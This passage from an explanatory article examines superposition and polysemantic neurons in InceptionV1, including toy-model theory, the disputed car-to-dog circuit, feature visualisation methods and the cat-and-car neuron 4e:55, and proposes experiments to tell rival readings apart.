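A network can also share neurons when it combines features. One neuron can detect that two features are both present by computing ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1). Detecting every pair among 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that far fewer are enough in principle. In its construction, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, a readout averages all the neurons connected to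 both features. However, the savings appear only at very large scale. Shi and colleagues note that one factor in the bound is already about 25 billion for a million features.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network with random weights allows the same readouts. Recovering a combination of features from a layer therefore does not show that training put it there, or that later layers use it.

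Training doesn't always find shared computations, even when they would help. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it handled all of them approximately. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested, which is unusually direct evidence of a working readout.

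The circuit that connects a car detector to dog neurons mainly concerns how the car feature is stored, because mixed4c has already detected the car. How the next layer uses that information is disputed.

### Limited capacity

The toy models suggest that neurons become polysemantic because the network has too few of them. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, made this more precise by defining the capacity of a feature, which is the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

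$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature that overlaps with no other feature has a capacity of 1, and the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the example with neurons A and B, each dog feature has a capacity of 1/2 and the car feature has 2/3, so the three features use 1.67 of the two dimensions.

Training should give capacity to whichever feature would reduce the loss most. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a model that estimates a weighted sum of squared features, Σ*v<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, using fewer neurons than there are features. The best allocation is

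$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the importance of the feature, and *λ* is a cutoff that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The kurtosis *k* measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, so it is high for sparse features. The formula applies when *k* is above 3. Otherwise, the most important features get a dimension each and the model ignores the rest.

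For features that are zero 80% of the time and otherwise spread evenly around zero, *k* is 9. Features with an importance above *λ* then get a whole dimension, those below *λ*/4 get nothing, and those in between get part of one. A feature with an importance of *λ*/2 gets a third of a dimension. With six features and three neurons, a feature 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension, however sparse the features are.

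If InceptionV1 works like the model, its most important features should have dedicated directions, and the features that share directions should be moderately important. This is worth checking, but the model assumes that features occur independently and uses only one layer, so its exact cutoffs probably don't apply to InceptionV1.

### Accidents of training

A network can also develop polysemantic neurons when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the network's random initial weights. Their model reconstructs *n* features from at least as many hidden neurons, using the same weights to encode and decode, as the basic toy model does. The loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. Each training input contains only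 one feature.

Training increases a feature's larger weights faster than its smaller ones, while the penalty reduces them all by the same amount. The neuron that happens to start with the largest weight for a feature therefore usually ends up as the only neuron representing it. Sometimes one neuron starts with the largest weight for two features. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the neuron stops representing the weaker one. If the signs are opposite, the neuron can keep representing both, because the output ReLU separates them.

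The chance that two given features collide in this harmless way is 1/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of neurons. With *n* features there are about *n*<sup>2</sup>/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly *n*<sup>2</sup>/(4*m*). For 256 features, this formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers in this range matched the formula closely.

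On this account, widening a layer gradually reduces the number of polysemantic neurons, and some remain even when the layer has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Finding fewer polysemantic neurons after widening a layer therefore does not show that the original layer was too small for its features.

The specific mechanism doesn't transfer directly to InceptionV1, because it depends on both positive and negative hidden activations, and ReLU removes the negative ones. The toy model's features also never occur together, so sharing a neuron does no harm. If they sometimes did, training would favour separating them. The more general idea, that a network's starting point can lead features to share neurons, is more plausible. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports related evidence from comparing networks trained with an L1 penalty on activations with one that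 had no penalty but started with negative biases. The latter's neurons were about as pure as those of the best penalised network, and its loss was lower.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons respond to several unrelated features, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons, but finding a shared neuron doesn't show that the network had too few neurons for its features.

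The simplest alternative is a rotation. If two orthogonal features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own neuron. A rotation alone can't explain sharing after ReLU, because ReLU outputs are never negative, and orthogonal directions with no negative weights have no neurons in common.

A calculation that uses two features together can produce sharing even after ReLU. For example, a network might multiply two values by using the identity

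$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

Its neurons would approximate the squares by responding to different ranges of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Someone who varied one input at a time would find that each neuron could respond to changes in either *x* or *y*, and might call the neurons polysemantic, even though there are only two features and there may be dozens of neurons.

A layer could also represent features by something other than directions. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0.5 for one object and 1 for another. Later neurons with suitable thresholds could tell the objects apart, although both lie along the same direction. More extremely, a layer might memorise images with arbitrary codes. Four neurons that are either on or off have enough combinations to label 16 images, and each neuron would be on for eight images that needn't have anything in common. Ordinary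 training is unlikely to produce the most elaborate codes of this kind, because they need extremely precise weights.

The researcher may also have missed what the inputs share. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a version of this problem in language models, where inputs that seem to involve different concepts may contain the same word. For example, a neuron that responds to text about both river banks and savings banks might just detect the word "bank".

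According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from rotations or training noise. The toy models show that superposition *can* produce polysemantic neurons, so evidence that it does so for a particular neuron in InceptionV1 has to come from that neuron's connections.

### What a superposition circuit must contain

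The example with neurons A and B shows roughly what those connections should look like. The car feature has to come from a separate source upstream, as in any version of the mixing account, and here that source needs positive weights into both neurons.

The car also has to be spread over at least two neurons, because A alone can't distinguish dog<sub>1</sub> from car. The other features of those neurons should be unrelated, or at least rarely occur together. Suppose each dog feature is present in 1% of images, as the car is, but half of all images with one dog feature also contain the other. The two dog features would coincide in 0.5% of images, and about a third of the car readings would be false. The error would be worse if the other features were a dog's snout and a dog's fur, which occur together even more often.

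Finally, later layers have to recover each feature from the combination of neurons. In the example, a neuron that detects the first dog needs a positive weight from A and a negative weight from B, while a car neuron needs positive weights from both and a threshold that neither can reach alone. A later neuron that added A and B to detect dogs in general would respond twice as strongly to a car as to a dog. To detect either dog without responding to cars, the network would have to compute |A − B|, which takes an extra layer.

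Weights with the right signs would be suggestive, but changing the activations is a better test. Raising A alone should make later layers respond as if to the first dog, and raising A and B together should make them respond as if to a car. Researchers should also check whether the layer contains a purer car neuron. If it does, later layers could use that neuron instead of the readout. In that case, silencing the car signal in A and B would do little harm to the network's recognition of cars.

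## The car detector that feeds dog neurons

One published candidate for a circuit of this kind runs from the car detector in mixed4c to a group of neurons in the next layer, mixed4d, that seemed to have little to do with cars. Olah and Cammarata found it in 2019, and Olah and colleagues presented it in 2020 as "Cars in Superposition". Cammarata now thinks they misread it.

### The 2020 finding

Olah and colleagues reported that the output of a good car detector went to several neurons in the next layer that mainly seemed to be detecting other things, particularly dogs, rather than to a dedicated car detector, as might be expected. They interpreted this as a way to save space. They argued that as long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately, and the network doesn't have to dedicate a neuron to cars.

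The location is consistent with polysemanticity, since mixed4d is the first layer with neurons that respond to several unrelated subjects, according to the catalogue in *Feature Visualization*. But receptive fields at that depth are large enough to cover whole objects, so a property that different kinds of object share, such as their pose, could also first appear there.

The 2020 essay listed superposition among its circuit motifs, patterns its authors said they had seen "over and over" in InceptionV1 and other models. But the car circuit was the only example of superposition they published, and Cammarata writes that it was the only one he ever saw. His co-authors may have seen others, or the phrase may have described the other motifs better than this one.

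### What "deliberate" can mean

The essay's argument that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate" depends on ruling out that the network mixed cars and dogs because it couldn't detect them separately. Layer mixed4c already had a pure car neuron, so the mixing must have happened afterwards.

The network could also have easily avoided mixing cars with dogs. One of the four branches of mixed4d applies 1×1 convolutions directly to mixed4c, with no bottleneck. A neuron there could copy the car detector with a single weight of 1, using only one of the layer's 528 neurons. There is good evidence that the mixing was deliberate, if "deliberate" only means that nothing upstream forced it.

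A stronger meaning is that training favoured the mixing because it improved the network's predictions. Consider the weight *w* from the car detector to one of the dog neurons. Ignoring position and the bottleneck, the gradient that training uses to adjust it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{\text{images}} x_{\text{car}}\, g$$

where *L* is the loss, *x*<sub>car</sub> is the car detector's activation, and *g* is the change in the loss per unit increase in the dog neuron's total. Only images that activate the car detector contribute to the sum. If exciting the dog neuron on those images led the network to mistake cars for dogs, *g* would mostly be positive, and training would reduce *w*. ImageNet has several classes of car, so training had plenty of chances to do this. A large positive weight that survived probably helped the network with cars, or at least did little harm.

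Gradient descent can leave a connection in place because it helps or merely because it does little harm. Lecomte and colleagues' work on incidental polysemanticity showed that features can end up sharing a neuron because of the random initial weights, and stay there because sharing does no harm. Setting *w* to zero in the trained network would help distinguish the two cases. If the loss rises, the network was using the connection. But that wouldn't show that the benefit was saving a neuron, because the loss would also rise if cars and dogs had something in common that was worth detecting.

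A more mundane possibility is that the mixing happens in the bottlenecks, and the dog neurons receive features that are already mixed. The 3×3 branch of mixed4d compresses 512 input channels into 144, and the 5×5 branch compresses them into 32. Suppose one bottleneck channel has a weight of 0.9 from a snout detector and 0.3 from the car detector. Any later neuron that uses this channel to detect snouts also receives some excitation from cars, whether or not that is useful. This can't explain neurons in the 1×1 and pooling branches, which have no bottleneck, so it would help to know which branches the dog neurons belong to.

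Linsefors draws a similar distinction for transformers, the networks behind language models, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026). She argues that transformers probably compress features in the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information between layers, but not in their neurons. Her reasons include the noise that interference would cause if superposition were everywhere, and the stream's greater need for compression. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, but its bottlenecks also have to fit many features into few channels.

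### The missing readout

A superposition circuit needs a separate source for the car feature, several neurons that share it with other features, and a readout that recovers it. The 2020 essay showed the first two. For the readout, it gave only the general argument that a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly orthogonal directions. That argument shows that a readout is possible, but not that this network has one.

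Dog detectors also seem poorly suited to representing cars, because a photograph of one dog can activate detectors for its snout, fur and ears at once, and a later layer might respond to that combination as it would to a car. The problem would be smaller if the neurons detected breeds or poses that rarely appear together.

There is a better version of the superposition reading, which uses another neuron as a switch. Suppose that neuron A responds to dog snouts and to cars, while neuron D responds to any dog and never to cars. Two readouts can then separate A's meanings:

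$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A-D), \qquad \text{snout} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+D-1)$$

| In the image | A | D | car readout | snout readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog, snout visible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog, snout out of view | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car, and dog with snout out of view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The readouts fail only when a car and a dog appear together, the condition Olah and colleagues stated. The same switch could serve other neurons, such as one that responds to dog fur and pianos. With *n* such neurons and one switch, a layer could represent 2*n* + 1 features using *n* + 1 neurons. This would explain why a network with so many dog neurons might store other features in them. It wouldn't explain why the car feature has to go to several of them, since one is enough, although extra copies might make the readout less noisy.

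If the network works this way, later car neurons should have positive weights from the shared neurons and a negative weight from a general dog neuron. The 2020 essay did not test for this pattern. Its standard for curve detectors was higher, since one of its seven arguments about them was that later neurons use them in the expected way.

### The 2026 re-tracing

Cammarata writes that he and Olah used to think the dog neurons were a "high-dimensional hiding place" for the car feature, which later neurons would read back out. He now says that no later neuron does this, and that the circuit shows "ordinary generalization and composition". He describes his essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

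An October 2026 article in Chinese from the technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that Cammarata's team used automated agents to run two kinds of experiment on the circuit. Gradient tracing calculates how much a small change in one neuron would change later neurons, which shows where its signal goes. Ablation removes a neuron or a connection and measures what changes. It is a useful check on gradient tracing because a later neuron that ReLU has set to zero has a gradient of zero, even if a larger change would activate it.

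According to Leiphone, these experiments showed that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two symmetrical sides. They mark the car signal as "facing forward" and pass it to both the car circuits and the dog circuits. The neurons had looked like dog detectors partly because feature visualisation tends to produce images of dogs in this network.

On this reading, a neuron for the front of a car could combine a "facing the camera" feature with evidence of headlights and metal, and a neuron for a dog's face could combine the same feature with evidence of fur. This is ordinary composition, in which a layer builds complex features from shared, simpler ones, so later layers don't need to undo any mixing.

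Much of the old reading still holds under the new one. The car detector in mixed4c is still separate from the dog detectors, so the circuit remains good evidence against intertwined detection. The wiring also still combines features that were separate in earlier layers, as the union of left-facing and right-facing dog heads does. But Cammarata rejects the claim that the combined features are unrelated.

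The car detector responds to wheels below windows, which suggests a car seen from the side or at an angle. This fits awkwardly with the new reading that the mixed4d neurons detect camera-facing objects, because a car's wheels are mostly hidden from the front, where headlights and a grille would seem to be more useful features. Perhaps the detector also responds to front views, with the windscreen as the window and the tyres just visible at the corners. Or perhaps the mixed4d neurons also need evidence of symmetry. A neuron that required input from both the car detector and a symmetry detector would respond to a symmetrical view of a car but not to a side view. Leiphone doesn't describe any such additional inputs or give measurements from the ablations, so it is hard to judge how much of the neurons' behavior the new description explains.

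Cammarata's claim that nothing reads the combination is also hard to establish. If Leiphone is right that the signal reaches the car circuits, some later car neurons do use these neurons, so the claim must be that no later neuron combines them *to isolate cars from dogs*. The next layer alone has 832 neurons that might do this, and the readout could consist of many small weights instead of a few large ones. The readout might also lie outside the car circuits, since the 2020 essay proposed that later layers recover the dog feature. Dog neurons in those layers could do that by using other evidence of a car to cancel the false signal, and a search for car readouts would miss them.

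### Tests that would separate the readings

Ordinary photographs are a weak test because many ImageNet dogs look at the camera, so a neuron that detects dogs and one that detects camera-facing objects would respond strongly to many of the same pictures. Varying the object and its pose independently would be a better test. Leiphone mentions a method it calls dissociating the axes of generalization, which may have done something like this.

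| Test image | Prediction if cars and dogs share the neuron by superposition | Prediction if the neuron detects symmetrical objects facing the camera |
|---|---|---|
| dog from the front | strong | strong |
| dog from the side | depends on the dog feature | weak |
| car from the front | depends on the car detector's response | strong |
| car from the side | depends on the car detector's response | weak |
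| owl or train from the front | weak | strong |

The images of dogs are the least informative, because a neuron that stores cars by superposition might have frontal dog faces as its other feature. The owl and the train are more useful because they are neither dogs nor cars, so superposition would not easily explain a strong response to them unless the neuron happened to store them too. For the cars, experimenters should choose front and side views that activate the mixed4c detector equally. Under the superposition hypothesis, the detector should then contribute about equally to the mixed4d neuron for both views, whereas under the camera-facing hypothesis, the neuron itself should respond much more to the front view. Researchers could also mirror half of a photograph of an asymmetrical object to make it symmetrical, which would show whether symmetry matters apart from pose.

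The signs of the downstream weights would do little to distinguish a readout for cars from a detector for the fronts of cars. A readout for cars needs positive weights from the shared neurons and negative weights from a general dog neuron. On Cammarata's reading, a detector for the fronts of cars would probably have the same pattern, because facing the camera is evidence for the front of a car and a dog's fur is evidence against it.

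Editing the weights would be more informative. Olah and colleagues wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of such an edit. The natural edit is to zero the weights from the car detector to the supposed dog neurons and leave its other outputs in place. If later layers recover cars from those neurons, the later layers' responses to cars should weaken at every angle at which the detector normally fires. If the neurons add information about pose, responses should weaken mainly for front views. If the connections are a harmless by-product of the bottleneck, little should change, and the network might even improve slightly.

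A small effect would still be ambiguous, because other neurons in mixed4d may carry the same information. InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a layer, so all information about cars must pass through mixed4d to reach later layers. But later layers could detect a car from separate signals for wheels, windows and headlights, without a car neuron in mixed4d. A useful second experiment would therefore add a signal instead of removing one. Researchers could record how a car changes the shared neurons' activations, then add that change to the activations for a photograph of an empty beach. If later layers can recover the car signal from the shared neurons, they should respond as if the beach had a car on it. If Cammarata's interpretation is right, the added pattern should modestly support both car fronts and dog faces, without strongly activating the detectors for either.

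### Replications and replies

No one seems to have independently replicated either tracing, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of this kind. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), the closest related work, found that sparse autoencoders can split some polysemantic neurons in the network's early layers into purer features. This suggests that the layers contain directions more specific than their neurons, but demonstrating a complete superposition circuit would also require evidence that later neurons use those directions.

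Work on language models has paid more attention to what neurons do downstream. Tigges and colleagues include two case studies of how a model disambiguates neurons with mixed meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Someone who studied only the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The mixed4d neurons could work similarly, with "facing the camera" in place of "John", but this example can't show that they do.

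The published replies to Cammarata mostly concern his broader claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, includes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also objected that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). In *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, van Rooyen (2026) reports that South African experts said the findings were unverified.

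None of these objections is about the car circuit, which Olah and Cammarata found, and Olah is not among the critics quoted. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

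## The cat-and-car neuron and what visualisation shows

If Cammarata is right about the mixed4d neurons, feature visualisation led researchers to mistake detectors of camera-facing objects for dog detectors. The same technique supplied much of the evidence that neuron 4e:55, in the next layer, responds to cats and cars for unrelated reasons. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a single shape. Choosing between the two descriptions requires knowing how researchers make feature visualisations and how these images can mislead.

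### Synthesising an image

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as finding the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(\Phi_{l,j}(x) - R_\theta(x)\big)$$

where Φ<sub>l,j</sub> is the activation of neuron *j* in layer *l*, and *R<sub>θ</sub>* is a penalty on images that look unnatural. *Feature Visualization* mostly used the activation of the whole channel as the objective. This rewards an image that repeats the same pattern many times.

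The image starts as random noise. The computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big(\Phi_{l,j}(x_t) - R_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

where *η* is the step size. This is gradient ascent, the same procedure that training uses on the weights but uphill instead of downhill.

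Without a penalty, gradient ascent mostly produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, because both pass more of the gradient to some pixels than to their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, suppresses these patterns but also weakens genuine edges. Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels stops activating the neuron when the image moves by a pixel or two, while an eye remains recognisable. Adding a learned model of what photographs look like gives the most realistic images, but makes it unclear whether a whisker comes from the neuron or the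 learned model.

The objective usually has many local peaks, and technical choices affect which one the image reaches. For example, *Feature Visualization* describes taking the steps in spatial frequencies instead of individual pixels. This doesn't move the peaks, but it changes which direction is steepest, so the same starting noise can lead to a different image.

### Several images for one neuron

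A single image can easily hide a neuron's second facet. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2009 finding by Erhan and colleagues that different random starting images usually led to the same final image. They also thought that a neuron with several facets could produce an inappropriate blend, with different parts of the image drifting towards different facets.

They solved this by starting from photographs. For a neuron in a hidden layer of a network similar to AlexNet, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most. They recorded the activations each image produced in the network, reduced these to two dimensions, and grouped the images into clusters, usually ten. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and ran gradient ascent from each blurry average.

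For neurons that detect whole classes, they clustered the training photographs of the class instead. The synthetic images for the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Some looked so much like fruit that the network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second.

*Feature Visualization* describes this approach as having had limited success and proposes a simpler one, which is to optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image, the computer multiplies the activations of every pair of channels in a layer and adds up the products over all positions:

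$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i]\cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

This table of numbers, called a Gram matrix, records which channels are active together but not where. To compare two images *a* and *b*, the computer writes out each one's matrix as a long list of numbers and scales the list to length 1, which gives *u<sub>a</sub>* and *u<sub>b</sub>*. The diversity term is then

$$C = -\sum_{a \neq b} u_a \cdot u_b$$

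which is highest when the lists have the least in common. Moving the same patch of fur to another corner hardly changes *G*, so the images have to differ in content.

For neuron 4a:143, the ordinary method produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested fur instead. Photographs supported the fur interpretation, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

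The diversity term can also cause errors, because it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ. Both methods are much better at finding differences than similarities. Sorting photographs into ten clusters gives ten clusters even if the neuron has only one facet, and the diversity term penalises similarities, including the property that the neuron detects. Anything that appears in all the diverse images despite this penalty is therefore a good candidate for a shared property.

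### Photographs and drawings

An alternative to gradient ascent is to look at the photographs that activate a neuron most, known as dataset examples. These show what the neuron does in practice, and researchers can also look at weaker activations, which gradient ascent doesn't show. But things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs, so a neuron that fires for photographs of dogs on lawns could be detecting either the dogs or the grass.

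Feature visualisation helps with this problem. According to Olah and colleagues, everything in a synthetic image is there because it made the neuron fire more. This is true except for details that come from the penalty or the diversity term. But a detail may have increased the neuron's firing only slightly, and the image doesn't show how much each one contributed.

A third method is to draw or render images that vary one property at a time, as researchers did with curves to test curve detectors. This gives the clearest answers, but someone has to think of the property first. Olah and colleagues recommended all three methods, along with evidence from the weights, and considered feature visualisation and dataset examples together "already quite a strong argument". They published no test of 4e:55 with drawn shapes.

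### Cats, foxes and cars

*Feature Visualization* introduced the neuron in 2017 as an example of "strange mixtures of ideas". Its diverse visualisations of the neuron showed cats, foxes and cars, and the article concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

By 2020, the list of things the neuron responded to was cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argued from synthetic images that it was detecting these things and "not some subtle shared feature". The images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

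This argument is reasonable, because gradient ascent should not add whiskers if the neuron detects only an outline. But it fails if whiskers raise the activation only a little and the neuron mainly responds to something else, or if the whiskers are part of the outline, since they fan outwards from the muzzle.

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, gives a different argument. If the neuron detected some property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. The article reports that researchers have tested similar neurons this way and that only cats and cars activated them.

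The reasoning is sound, but it rules out only one property at a time. A neuron that doesn't respond to snakes or ferrets isn't detecting sleekness, but it could still be detecting a shape they lack. The article also describes generating images that highly activate the neuron and looking for snakes among them. If gradient ascent produces some subjects more readily than others, snakes might be missing even though a photograph of one would activate the neuron. The 2017 images also already included foxes, so "only cats and cars" was too narrow a description of 4e:55.

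### V shapes and round shapes

Cammarata now describes the neuron as detecting a sharp V that opens outwards. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press report, he reached this description by re-examining the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons and the images that activate it. Besides cats and cars, the neuron responds strongly to the outlines of fox faces and to some rising flames and columns of water. Leiphone also lists the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat.

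The flames and water jets are the best evidence for the new description. They have no eyes, whiskers, fur or shiny bonnets, so nothing on the 2020 list would lead us to expect a response to them. The list could be extended to include them, but it would need a new entry for each such discovery, while "a V" would cover them all. A flame that activates the neuron at 80% of its maximum would be much stronger evidence than one at 10%, but neither press report gives activations.

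Cat legs fit the V-shape description less well, because two legs standing apart look like an upside-down V, and neither report includes them among the V-shaped things. The description should include both orientations if the neuron responds to a V either way up. If it responds only to a V that opens upwards, its response to legs must have another explanation, and the neuron may have a second facet after all.

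Leiphone describes two changes in method. One was to adjust the penalties so that the synthetic image had to follow the "activation paths" of real images. In other words, it had to activate the chosen neuron by way of the same earlier neurons that photographs use. One simple way to do this, though not necessarily Cammarata's, would be to maximise

$$\Phi_{l,j}(x) - R_\theta(x) - \lambda \sum_{k<l} \lVert a_k(x) - a_k(x_{\text{real}})\rVert^2$$

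where *a<sub>k</sub>* is the list of activations in layer *k*, *x*<sub>real</sub> is a photograph that activates the neuron, and *λ* sets how closely the synthetic image has to imitate it.

This would suppress strange ways of reaching a high activation, but it has the same weakness as dataset examples. With a large *λ*, the result is close to a copy of the photograph and includes whatever happened to be in it. A constrained image based on a cat will look like a cat even if the neuron responds only to the V. The constraint can remove a misleading detail, but we need to compare many different subjects to see that they all contain a V.

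The other change was to study both the positive and negative sides, or poles, of the neuron's total before ReLU. Researchers find the negative pole by minimising the total instead of maximising it. According to Leiphone, round shapes such as round faces, balls and car wheels push 4e:55 in the negative direction.

Because of ReLU, later layers can't use this neuron to distinguish a ball from a blank wall. The negative pole is still informative about the neuron's inputs, because an image can push the total below its resting level only through negative weights. We would expect a neuron that detects pointed things to be inhibited by round things in general. But this inhibition doesn't prove that the neuron detects pointed things, since a detector for cat faces might also have negative weights from round shapes if these helped to rule out owls and pandas.

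### Why synthetic images fill up with dogs

The new description implies that the fur and whiskers in the older images were partly misleading. Leiphone attributes them to ImageNet having so many photographs of cats and dogs that gradient ascent takes a shortcut through them. It says the image for the supposed dog neurons in mixed4d gets stuck in a "dog basin".

This could happen if, for example, a neuron has a weight of 1 from a V detector and a weight of 0.05 from each of 40 neurons for fur, snouts and ears. A photograph of a pointed animal face activates the V detector at 1 and perhaps four of the 40 at 1, so the V detector contributes 1 and those four neurons contribute only 0.2. A synthetic image doesn't have to look like a real animal, so it can activate all 40 at once. If each reaches 2, together they contribute 4, and the image is mostly fur and snouts.

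InceptionV1 has many such neurons because it has to distinguish many breeds of dog. Gradient ascent also produces fur easily, because fur is a local texture that can start anywhere in the noise, whereas a large V needs two long edges in the right places. Once some fur has appeared, adding a snout next to it is probably the quickest way to increase the activation.

The fur in this example is only partly an artefact. The neuron has positive weights from the fur neurons, but the synthetic image exaggerates their importance. Olah and colleagues could therefore have been right that whiskers excite 4e:55 but wrong about what it mainly detects.

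The explanation also works better for the mixed4d neurons than for 4e:55. ImageNet has only five classes of domestic cat, so a general bias towards common subjects should have produced dogs in the images of 4e:55, but they showed cats and foxes. Something about this neuron favours those faces. It may respond to pointed ears and a narrow chin, or it may have a dedicated input for cat faces. Cats and cars also appear among the neuron's dataset examples, which were not generated by gradient ascent.

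### Separating the two readings

Ordinary photographs of cats are nearly useless for deciding between the readings, because a cat's face seen from the front has both the V and the whiskers. The table compares the totals before ReLU for three hypothetical neurons. *V*, *cat* and *car* are each 1 if that feature is present and 0 if not, where *cat* and *car* stand for details such as whiskers and headlights.

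| Image | *V* − 0.2 | *cat* + *car* − 0.2 | 0.6*V* + 0.4*cat* + 0.4*car* − 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat's face from the front | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| pointed front of a car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| V with no cat or car | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| cat with no V visible | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| none of these | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

All three neurons respond identically to the images that made 4e:55 famous. The first detects only the V, the second mixes separate cat and car features, and the third does some of both. The third is worth taking seriously because it would explain both the flames and the whiskers. Distinguishing it from the first requires images of cats without a V. The only possible mention of such images in the press reports is "round faces", which could belong to any animal.

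Persian cats, which have round, flat faces, and Scottish Folds, whose ears lie close to the head, would be suitable. Photos of these breeds are better than photos with a cat's ears edited out, because editing might leave marks that the network responds to. If 4e:55 detects only a V, a Persian's face should activate it about as weakly as a teddy bear's. If it has a separate input for cats, the Persian's face should activate it much more strongly.

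Drawings allow finer control over the V shape than flames do. Researchers could vary the angle between the two lines, rotate the V, round off its point and change its size. A V detector should respond most strongly at one angle and orientation, and its response should fall smoothly on either side, as the responses of curve detectors do for orientation. These measurements would also make the description "V shape" more precise. At present it is loose enough that an observer looking for a V can find one in a collar, a wine glass or a pair of open scissors. If the neuron responded most strongly to, say, a 60-degree V opening upwards, researchers could predict which of these objects should activate it.

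Another test is to cover the wheels in a photograph of a car. Leiphone lists wheels among the things that inhibit the neuron, so covering them should *increase* the activation. On the older reading, covering them should make little difference, or reduce the activation if the wheels help the network to recognise a car.

The neuron's position in the network also limits how it could detect a V. It is in the 1×1 branch of mixed4e, so it takes input from a single grid position in mixed4d and can't combine a left stroke and a right stroke from different positions into a V. Some neurons in mixed4d must already respond to the V, or to the pointed objects that contain it. If the strongest inputs turned out to be one neuron for cat faces and another for car fronts, the V would be a coincidence or, at best, a reason training grouped them.

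A property inferred from pictures of flames and fireboats will fit those pictures, so they are a poor test of it. DeepTech describes a procedure that avoids this problem, which Cammarata's team used on 200 randomly chosen neurons, apparently in language models. AI agents used each neuron's description to write new examples that should activate it and similar examples that shouldn't. Where the descriptions could be assessed, 76% of the examples that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of those that shouldn't. A comparable result for 4e:55, using images of V shapes and near misses, would be much stronger evidence than a gallery of the photographs that activate it most.

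### How far the strongest images can mislead

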